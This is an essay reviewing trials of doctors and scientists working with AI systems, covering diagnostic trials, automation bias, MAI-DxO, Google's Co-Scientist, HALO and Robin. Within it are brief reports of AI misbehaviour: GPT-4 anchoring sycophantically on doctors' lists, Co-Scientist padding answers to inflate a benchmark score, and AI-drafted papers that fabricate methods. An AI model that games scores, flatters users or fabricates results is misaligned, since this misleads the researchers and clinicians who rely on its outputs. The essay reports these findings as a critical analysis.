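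Language models have been uneven at listing possible diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test in which researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, but the models did poorly at generating differentials. The final diagnosis comes after most of the findings are in, so there is much less left to guess. Medical students scored the answers against a standard manual, so a model may have lost marks for a list that differed from the manual's but still contained the true illness.

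### Trials of who goes first

Early evidence on doctors working with AI was discouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors who could use it gained almost nothing, perhaps because many of them had little practice in prompting a language model.

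Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better-organised exchange would help. They used the same cases and scoring, again with GPT-4, but wrote instructions that took the model and the doctor through a fixed routine. Seventy physicians took part, nearly all in internal medicine. Twenty-seven pasted each case into the system and could read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered by themselves, using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's opinion, and kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the model could also point out where the two opinions agreed and differed, and criticise each diagnosis.

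Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave its opinion second. The second group had scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's opinion, and the model alone averaged 87 percent. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of ten points. The difference was clearer in the final diagnosis and the next steps, where the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percent better. The order made hardly any difference in the part of the answer that gave evidence for and against each diagnosis.

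The 75 percent baseline is a weak point in the design because it comes from the first answers of the same 43 doctors who later revised them. Some of their seven-point gain may come from looking at the case again. The AI-first doctors answered only once, so a second look can't explain their larger gain.

Everett and colleagues credit their routine for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because the model alone scored about the same in both. However, 32 percent of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one, so experience could account for part of the improvement. Finding out how much would require randomly assigning doctors to the plain model or the customised one.

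The trial also showed that a model can anchor on a doctor. The model had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers while forming its own opinion. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48 percent of the cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent of those where the model did. The researchers connect this with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that training on human ratings can reinforce. A second opinion that repeats the doctor's list adds nothing to her hypothesis set, but she may still find it reassuring. Among doctors in the group that went first, 97 percent agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential.

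Everett and colleagues also suspect that doctors anchor on the model when it gives its diagnoses first. The 3 percent figure, if it means what it appears to, is evidence against this, because doctors who anchored would have taken their three diagnoses from the model's five.

Neither order produced two independent opinions, because one party always had the other's answer. An easy fix would be to have the doctor write down her list while the program sends the model only the case, then show both lists once they are complete. A few doctors in the trial did something like this by mistake when they pasted in the case without their answers, but there were too few for a comparison.

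### When the advice is wrong

Staying close to a good list does little harm, so who names the first hypothesis matters most when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the harm from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

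| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each radiologist could see the image and could have rated it without help, so this looks like a clear case of automation bias. But the table compares wrong advice with right advice, so the drop includes any help the right advice gave. The table also doesn't distinguish radiologists who copied a mistake from those who would have made it anyway.

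Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated the two in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor. When the assistant rated a wrong diagnosis highly, the doctor's first choice matched it 56 percent of the time if she could see it and 39 percent if she couldn't.

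About two-thirds of the apparent copying would probably have happened anyway, because doctors and models make some of the same mistakes. The other 17 points suggest automation bias, although the study was too small to rule out chance. Subtracting the errors doctors would have made anyway measures this bias much better than counting how often they agree with a faulty machine, and other trials could easily do the same.

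The assistant still helped overall. The correct illness was among the doctor's three diagnoses in 75 percent of assisted consultations and 62 percent of unassisted ones. The unassisted doctors had no reference works, so the benefit in an ordinary practice is probably smaller. One of the three researchers works for the assistant's maker.

Other trials have found fewer cases of harm. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that in a 2026 trial on complex kidney cases, doctors rarely gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. In Everett's trial, the doctors who used the AI second improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The radiologists may have done so much worse because the AI gave them a single category, which left little to question, whereas the other doctors saw written reasons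 or several alternatives.

There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors saw patients whom a chatbot had already assessed. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but such a test would probably not detect a doctor who accepts one wrong suggestion in fifty.

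### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, would remove the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", the design Koon favours, in which the person names the hypotheses and the machine only gives evidence for and against each. For the patient who kept falling, the doctor might enter "nerve disease" and "clotting disorder". The system would show her that the weak legs support the first but the bleeding gums do not fit it. She does the abduction and makes the final judgment, while the machine does the deduction and part of the induction.

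Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version on a measure called the weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight = log [ P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | hypothesis is false) ]

With base-10 logarithms, a finding that is 100 times as probable with scurvy as without it has a weight of +2, and one that is a tenth as probable has a weight of −1. If the two findings are independent, the doctor can add the weights to get +1, which multiplies the odds of scurvy by ten. The separate weights show her which findings support the hypothesis and which count against it, which a single percentage would not. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same measure to images, and its demonstration displays positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

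In behavioural experiments, Le and colleagues compared this design with one that recommended an answer and another that gave only an explanation. People decided more accurately with the weights of evidence than with either alternative, and relied less on the AI. However, under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI when it is right, was slightly higher than with the design that recommended an answer.

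Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. Suppose the evaluative design leads doctors to reject an additional 4 percent of a system's right answers and an additional 20 percent of its wrong ones. If the system is right in 70 of 100 cases, they lose about 3 correct diagnoses and gain up to 6. If it is right in 95, they lose about 4 and gain at most 1. The design could therefore improve diagnosis with a mediocre system but worsen it with an excellent one, and systems have improved a good deal since 2024.

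*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. In an emergency department at night, the stakes are high but there is often too little time. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale.

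A larger problem is that if a doctor enters only nerve disease and a clotting disorder, the machine won't mention scurvy. To fix this, the machine could add its own hypotheses after the doctor has committed to a list, still without ranking any of them. Everett's routine comes fairly close to this, since its comparison table included both the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses, with comments on each.

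There is some evidence that doctors and AI models benefit from each other's suggestions. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that, in a study of 35 cases, residents (doctors in specialist training) did better after consulting a strong model's differential. The models also improved when given a differential that pooled several people's suggestions.

### When a team beats its better member

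Doctors generally did better with AI than without it in these trials, but where researchers also tested the AI alone, no group of doctors beat it. The first three rows below give scores on a marking scheme, and the last gives the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the top three.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
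| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In Everett's trial, the difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough that it could be chance. In the nephrology trial, doctors with AI were almost 20 points behind GPT-5.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern well beyond medicine. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations were more likely to succeed in tasks that people did better than the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

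The first of these has a plausible explanation. Someone who is better than the AI can often tell when to ignore it, while someone who is worse will more often replace a right answer with a wrong one when she overrules it. Doctors now seem to be worse than the AI at diagnosis from a written case, at least when they work outside their speciality. Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, so their analysis includes little about the language models in the later diagnostic trials, but the results of those trials fit it well.

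Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* seems to contradict this. It reports that mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors that partly cancelled out. Researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases.

The two findings are compatible if the method of combining matters. In the trials, a doctor read the AI's opinion and then decided, so the result depended on the doctor's ability to tell good advice from bad. The Max Planck study pooled diagnoses instead, so nobody had to persuade anyone else. Suppose a doctor's list omits the true illness in 25 of 100 cases and a model's list omits it in 13. If the omissions are unrelated, both lists omit it in only about 3 cases. If the model has read the doctor's list and repeats it,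 both omit it in 25. The anchoring in Everett's trial therefore matters even though the scores for the two orders were similar.

Somebody still has to choose a diagnosis from the longer list that pooling produces. But pooling should be particularly useful for abduction, because a wrong entry leads to an extra test, while leaving out the right one can be fatal for the patient.

### MAI-DxO

Microsoft went further and put all three steps inside one AI system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) presented it together with a benchmark called SDBench. In SDBench, a doctor or a program must ask questions and order examinations step by step, and the benchmark tracks the estimated cost.

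According to DoNews, a single model plays the roles of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most probable diagnoses and revises it as evidence comes in. The second chooses up to three tests per round whose results would help distinguish between those diagnoses, which is Heuer's principle for useful evidence. The third looks for findings that contradict the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost and can veto an expensive test that would add little. The fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions and the test names for mistakes.

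In the scurvy case, GPT-5 without these roles focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the surgery and the diet, and ordered the vitamin C test. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it shows what the roles are for, but not how often they help.

On the benchmark, OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6 percent of cases at an average cost of $7,850. Adding the roles raised accuracy to 85.5 percent at a similar cost ($7,184), or cut the cost by more than two-thirds, to $2,397, at a similar accuracy (79.9 percent). Across models from several developers, the roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying model, and the roles mainly improved the choice of what to test, which Peirce would have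 treated as part of the economy of research.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results that appeared in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Park Jung-min (2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, adds that physicians without references were right on 22 percent of the hard cases.

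The comparison was not entirely fair to the physicians. Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that they were internists and generalists, whereas hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. A generalist who can't name a rare disease can still refer the patient to someone who can. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where MAI-DxO also had a large lead. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study that found a smaller advantage in emergency diagnosis, with 67 percent for an OpenAI model and 55 percent for physicians.

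The challenger role is also limited, because one model plays all five doctors and they share its blind spots. The challenger can point out that nerve disease doesn't explain the bleeding gums, but if the model never connects the symptoms with scurvy, none of the five will suggest it. A different model as challenger, or a doctor who has written her own list of diagnoses, would probably be a better safeguard.

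### What is left for the doctor

A doctor whose job is to approve or reject the system's answer is responsible for errors she has little power to catch. MAI-DxO was wrong in about 17 of 100 very hard cases. A doctor who solves about a third of such cases by herself is unlikely to recognise which 17 they are, and if she overrules the system whenever she disagrees, she will usually be wrong.

A doctor can contribute more at the beginning, by writing her own list of possible illnesses before she sees the AI's. Her list may include an illness the AI missed, and she will notice where the two lists disagree. In Everett's trial, the doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, about a minute longer than the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

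The doctor also supplies most of the evidence. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that the written cases in the trials came with the history, examination and laboratory results already complete. Gathering these is a large part of diagnosis. The assistant in the Spanish study could suggest questions, but it had only the conversation to work from, so if the doctor had ignored a prompt about diet, it would have had no answer to weigh. Doctors may not keep this part of the work for long, because Microsoft plans to have real patients interact directly with MAI-DxO. Park reports that the clinical study will take place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, so nobody will know what the system does for patients until the study has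 results.

MAI-DxO weighs what a test would reveal against its price, but a biopsy can also hurt or injure the patient, and a patient may prefer some uncertainty to another week in hospital. The patient and the doctor should decide how much risk to accept for more certainty, much as Pareschi leaves the threshold for accusing a foreign government to the institution that must answer for the accusation.

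Finally, the doctor can check the facts behind the model's conclusion, which is easier than checking the conclusion itself. In one participant's session in Everett's trial, the model described a patient as having a fever. The participant reread the case and objected that it did not mention one. The temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the model withdrew the claim. The doctor had to read the case herself to catch the mistake, but she didn't have to be a better diagnostician than the model.

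## Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and scientists choose and test them

A biologist usually has to run an experiment to test a hypothesis, so she can test only a few of the many that a language model produces. Google's Co-Scientist therefore ranks the hypotheses it proposes. Scientists give it a goal, choose from its ranked list and do the laboratory work. The system does most of the abduction, and the scientists do the induction. Google first described Co-Scientist in February 2025, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reported how its hypotheses performed in three areas of biomedicine.

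### From a research goal to a ranked list

Co-Scientist is a group of agents, each with different instructions. In this study, they all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist describes her goal in ordinary language, using anything from a sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. She can add constraints, such as the techniques her laboratory can use. By default, the system looks for hypotheses that fit the goal and are plausible, new, testable and safe.

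A generation agent searches the literature and proposes the first hypotheses. It sometimes refines an idea by simulating a debate among experts. It can also look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true, and build a hypothesis from them.

A reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis. It quickly discards the obviously flawed ones and checks the rest against published work. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and evaluates each separately. If one is false, the agent assesses whether the hypothesis depends on it. This is a sensible response to Duhem's problem, and scientists who read the review can see auxiliary assumptions they might otherwise miss. But the agent can check these assumptions only against the literature and what the model learned in training. Negative results often go unpublished,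 so a drug that another laboratory tried without success can look like a new idea.

A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares the surviving hypotheses in pairs. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leaders. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and adds what it finds to the other agents' instructions for the next round. The scientist is on the loop while the system runs, since she can criticise a hypothesis, add her own or change the goal at any time. She is in the loop once the system has produced its list, because nobody tests a hypothesis until she has chosen it.

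### What an Elo rating records

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. A new hypothesis starts at 1,200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, their ratings R determine how likely A is to win, and the result then changes A's rating:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

new rating of A = R_A + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K determines how much a single match can change a rating. The example below sets K to 32, a common value in chess. A new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against one rated 1,400.

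| | Newcomer | Higher-rated hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the match | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Expected result | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Rating if the newcomer wins | 1,224 | 1,376 |
| Rating if the newcomer loses | 1,192 | 1,408 |

The newcomer gains 24 points for an unexpected win but loses only 8 for an expected defeat.

In Co-Scientist, a language model decides each match by simulating a debate about the two hypotheses and picking the better one, considering novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single short comparison instead of a debate. The ratings don't use experimental results, so a rating of 1,400 means that a hypothesis has tended to win these comparisons, not that it is probably true. Because novelty counts, a true hypothesis can lose to a more novel false one. The ratings are also relative, since one side gains what the other loses. If every hypothesis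 is false, one of them will still come first, which is the "best of a bad lot" problem again.

The ratings could still be related to the truth, because language models contain a lot of scientific knowledge. Google reported in 2025 that on multiple-choice science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were correct more often. It is harder to know whether this holds for questions that nobody has answered.

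Gottweis and colleagues used the same ratings to measure whether the system improves as it runs. Across 203 research goals, its later hypotheses had higher ratings than its early ones, which they take as a sign of better quality. But the meta-review agent tells the other agents what won earlier debates, so the later hypotheses may only be better at winning debates, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that this kind of loop reinforces any phrasing that reliably raises the reviewer's score, "whether it is an argument or an attack".

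Human experts showed a weaker preference for Co-Scientist than the Elo ratings suggested. For 11 difficult research goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than 2.5, which is always the average across four ranked systems. Google Research observed that the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, but 11 goals are far too few to establish how well AI judges agree with experts.

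### Thirty leukaemia drugs and five tests

The laboratory results are better evidence. In the first study, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates, favouring drugs that should act on several of the biological pathways involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. The researchers then tested the five on leukaemia cells. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited the cells, and two (pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate) did not.

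Binimetinib was effective at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, but using it against leukaemia was not entirely new. In an earlier clinical trial, it did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment, which is a different hypothesis that a test on cell lines does little to settle.

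The researchers next asked Co-Scientist for candidates that nobody had repurposed for this leukaemia and that had no supporting preclinical evidence. They describe this as a test "without oversight", although experts still reviewed the list and chose the top three. One of the three, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The usual measure of potency is the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum effect, so a lower figure means a more potent drug.

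| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 for half the maximum effect |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |
| TK6 (not leukaemia, for comparison) | 180 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the promising 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the comparison cells. But KIRA6 was less potent against HL-60 and MOLM-13 than against the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to stop those leukaemias might do more harm to healthy cells. The researchers suggest that the drug works best on leukaemias that resemble stem cells. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so by Peirce's rule it needs a separate test.

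The researchers also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly reinforced each other. In KG-1a cells, the drugs in some combinations reinforced each other, while those in others worked against each other. The number of successful combinations therefore depends on the cell line. The researchers chose the cell lines partly based on Co-Scientist's rationale, so the system had some influence over how its proposals were tested.

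### Whose success rate it is

Three successes out of five is an impressive rate for drug candidates, but it reflects both Co-Scientist's list and the oncologists' choices from it. Nobody in this study tested the other 25 drugs on the list, so the list's success rate could be anywhere from 3 in 30 (10 percent), if none of them works, to 28 in 30 (93 percent), if all of them do. If six of the 30 would inhibit leukaemia cells, someone who picked five at random would find one on average, and the oncologists' judgment would account for most of the difference between one and three.

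The oncologists were looking for properties that make a drug likely to work, so 60 percent is probably too high for the list as a whole. The sample is also so small that three out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even for the system and the oncologists together.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate the contribution of the system's ranking from that of the oncologists' selection. The laboratory would test the oncologists' choices alongside some drugs picked at random from the list and some that the tournament had ranked low, without telling the technicians which were which. If the high-ranked drugs worked more often than the low-ranked ones, the Elo ratings would be useful for choosing what to test. If only the oncologists' choices did well, most of the value would come from their selection. Google plans to make the system available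 through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, according to *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026), and the result matters to other users because not all of them will have a panel of oncologists.

Drugs that succeed in these tests are also still far from being proven treatments. A Nature Asia summary, which also covers Robin (a system that proposes hypotheses and interprets results), repeats the researchers' warning that the drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

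Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, which causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Co-Scientist worked with the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz to look for epigenetic causes, which are changes in how cells switch genes on and off without altering the DNA sequence. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and the system identified drugs that act on the three proposed targets. The team tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

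The third drug's failure is harder to interpret, because its target may have nothing to do with scarring, or the drug may not have affected the target strongly enough in the organoids. The success rate of two in three applies to hypotheses that experts had selected, and three hypotheses are too few to say much about whether the next one would succeed.

### The gene-transfer answer and the earlier papers

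The third study comes closest to abduction in Peirce's sense, because it started from a puzzling fact. The microbiologists José Penadés and Tiago Costa wanted to know why the same pieces of DNA turn up in very different bacteria. By contrast, "This drug will inhibit leukaemia cells" is a prediction, although it may rest on an explanatory hypothesis.

These pieces, called cf-PICIs, can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage uses its tail to attach to a bacterium, and a given tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was unclear how cf-PICIs reached so many species. Penadés and Costa's group had found through experiments that cf-PICIs can combine with the tails of different phages, but had not yet published this. They asked Co-Scientist to explain how cf-PICIs spread across species. Two days later, its top-ranked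 hypothesis matched their finding.

Penadés told the BBC in 2025 that the system had also offered four other hypotheses, that all of them made sense, and that he and his colleagues were now working on one they had never considered. The system's tournament ranked the right hypothesis first of the five. The experts did not need to choose among them because they already knew the answer.

Michael Le Page pointed out in *New Scientist* in 2025 that much of the answer was already in print. The group had published a paper in 2023 on how cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread, and had given it to Co-Scientist as background. At that time the researchers believed a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The system needed to go one step further, and it may have done so because it overlooked this restriction, which had held the researchers back. Penadés replied that the pieces had all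 been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

His reply seems right as a defence of the abduction, because most new explanations combine things people already know, and the researchers had read their own paper without taking the extra step. But the objection weakens the claim by Gottweis and colleagues that the system had "only minimal background information". The researchers also wrote the question after finding the answer, which may have made the question easier. To find out how often Co-Scientist is right, researchers would need to give it many questions with unpublished answers and report all the failures.

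PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* says in its headline that the mystery "took humans a decade". Comparing that with Co-Scientist's two days isn't fair, because the researchers' time included experiments that showed the explanation to be true, while the tournament would have produced a top-ranked hypothesis whether or not it was true.

### Three ways to share the work

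In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) extended Co-Scientist from proposing hypotheses to planning and running experiments and writing papers. They divided the work differently in each of three fields.

In materials science, the system planned and people ran most of the experiments. The team used a furnace in which hot gases react and leave a thin crystal on a surface. Published recipes often fail in another laboratory because furnaces differ in size and airflow. The researchers described their furnace and chemicals to the system, which worked out the temperatures, gas flows and quantities. According to Jiqizhixin's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, the system's recipes produced single-layer crystals of three semiconductors at the first attempt, including two that the team had never grown in that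 furnace. For these, the system translated its recipes into code that controlled the furnace.

A harder task was to find a safer way to make a material called an MXene. Co-Scientist generated 272 candidate recipes, and the researchers selected and refined some of the top-ranked ones. After 25 rounds of experiments, they obtained a layered crystal that closely resembles the target MXene, although they have not yet confirmed its atomic structure. When they tried to repeat the result, only 11.5 percent of attempts succeeded. The main cause of the failures was oxygen leaking into the furnace through poor seals. With new seals, a clean tube and better maintenance, the success rate rose to 68 percent.

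The leak shows how much the meaning of a failed experiment depends on auxiliary assumptions. If attempts are independent, a recipe with a 68 percent success rate will fail five times in a row about 0.3 percent of the time, so five failures would be strong evidence against it. In the leaking furnace, the same recipe would fail five times in a row 54 percent of the time. A system that received only the results and assumed that the furnace was sound would probably have rejected a good recipe. Here the researchers determined whether the failures contradicted the hypothesis or came from the procedure, a reagent, an instrument or the analysis, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists as something an AI scientist needs to be able to do.

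In biology, people and the system worked together more closely. Researchers grew engineered *E. coli* bacteria, which form colonies of different shapes depending on the concentration of a chemical. They gave Co-Scientist images of colonies at some concentrations, and it deduced how colonies would look at concentrations in between. The researchers checked these predictions against unpublished results. The predicted colonies were too round, but on the other three measures of shape they did not differ significantly from the real ones. This is weaker evidence than a demonstrated match, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Filling in values between known ones is also easier than predicting what an unfamiliar organism will do. Even so, such predictions could help a laboratory decide which concentrations to test.

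In computer science, people set the task of designing a better AI agent for answering medical questions, and the system then worked alone. It proposed designs, wrote the code, ran the tests and revised its designs. The result, Agent_H, generates 28 to 48 answers to a question and has AI judges eliminate all but one. It beat six leading models on two versions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

In early runs, the scoring did not penalise long answers enough, and Co-Scientist raised its score by making the answers very long, without a matching improvement in medical quality. Much of the advantage disappeared once the researchers added a penalty for length. The system had used a higher score as evidence of a better design, and people had to recognise that length was raising the score.

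Three practising doctors then compared answers to 106 medical questions without knowing which system had written them. Agent_H was significantly better than the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of nine measures, the risk of harm. This could be a real and important improvement, but one significant result among nine could easily be chance, so the comparison is worth repeating on that measure alone.

The system can also draft whole papers, which may describe methods the system never carried out. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports fabrication rates of 80 to 100 percent for existing systems and 4 percent for Co-Scientist with its safeguards. One safeguard penalises fabrication and plagiarism. Another compares the numbers in a draft with the records of the code the system ran, and removes claims that don't match. Thirty experts wrote 450 reviews of 150 papers without knowing which system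 had written each paper.

This is a large improvement, and checking claims against records is much more reliable than asking a model whether its paper is honest. But the check shows only that the code produced a number, and is little help in judging what the number means. The inflated scores from the long answers were also in the records, so a paper that reported them would have passed.

### HALO divides the proposing itself

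Scientists can contribute ideas to Co-Scientist at any stage, but they mostly choose from a finished list. *HALO* (Jeon, Chang et al., 2025) divides the abduction itself between a chemist and an AI system, and calls this division "co-abduction". HALO helps medicinal chemists improve a molecule that might become a drug. The chemist keeps the molecule's core and changes the fragments attached to it. There may be ten thousand to a million variants, and a change that improves one property often worsens another. A fragment that makes the molecule dissolve more easily, for example, might also make it more toxic to the liver.

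Jeon and colleagues first interviewed and observed five chemists at work. The chemists grouped molecules by which properties had improved, looked for recurring fragments in each group, and combined fragments from different groups. Existing AI tools helped the chemists produce variants but gave little support for reasoning about them. Language models also invented patterns, or drifted from the goal after several rounds of changes.

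HALO follows the same three steps:

1. The chemist and the AI generate variants, and the system groups them by which properties have improved or worsened.
2. A language model explains what the molecules in a group have in common and suggests how to repair the property that got worse. The chemist examines the groups and decides which suggestions to use.
3. The model suggests ways to combine strategies from different groups. The chemist tries them, edits the molecule and repeats the process until the properties are good enough.

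Suppose the molecules in one group dissolve well but don't pass easily into the brain, and those in another pass easily into the brain but dissolve poorly. The model might attribute the first pattern to a polar fragment and the second to an oily one. These are explanations in Peirce's sense, and the chemist can question them before she uses them to design a molecule. The molecule that combines the two fragments then tests both explanations. If it has neither advantage, at least one of the explanations is wrong, or the fragments interfere with each other.

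Ten medicinal chemists used both HALO and a simpler tool with the same AI model but no support for the three steps. They rated HALO significantly higher for observing candidates, identifying strategies and combining them, and for the quality and diversity of the molecules. Because both tools used the same model, the difference must come from how the tool organises the work. But ten people is a small group, and chemists may rate a tool higher if it resembles how they already work. The molecules are also still proposals for the laboratory, so a higher rating doesn't mean that more of them will become useful drugs.

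The chemists' behaviour may be more informative than their ratings. Many had an "aha" moment, after which they took more initiative, relied much less on the AI and edited the molecules by hand. Jeon and colleagues conclude that an AI system should offer varied suggestions before such a moment and intervene less after it. The timing fits their interpretation, but people may also do more by hand near the end of any design task, when only small changes remain. A study could test this by reducing the AI's involvement at random times and comparing the resulting molecules.

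HALO also shows the chemist the AI's groups and explanations from the start, so she could anchor on them, as GPT-4 seems to have anchored on the doctors' first answers. If the system groups molecules only by the properties it measures, a chemist may not think about a property it leaves out, such as how hard a molecule is to make. Writing down some ideas before seeing the AI's should help, as with the doctors. Co-Scientist's users could do this too, and the laboratory could then test some of their ideas alongside the system's.

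## Robin and Kosmos propose hypotheses and also interpret the results

Scientists who test Co-Scientist's ideas interpret the results themselves. Robin, a system from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, proposes hypotheses, interprets the test results and uses them to propose the next hypotheses. People name a disease and do the laboratory work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described the system in a 2025 preprint, *Robin*, and *Nature* published the study in May 2026. Robin's successor, Kosmos, runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset supplied by a scientist, who can't intervene until it has finished.

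### Robin's search for an eye treatment

Robin received only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries and has few treatments. An agent called Crow searched the literature, and Robin used 151 papers to propose ten possible causes, with a laboratory test for each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer whose cells swallow worn-out material from the eye's light-sensing cells. This process is called phagocytosis. If the cells do it badly in people with the disease, a drug that makes them swallow more might help.

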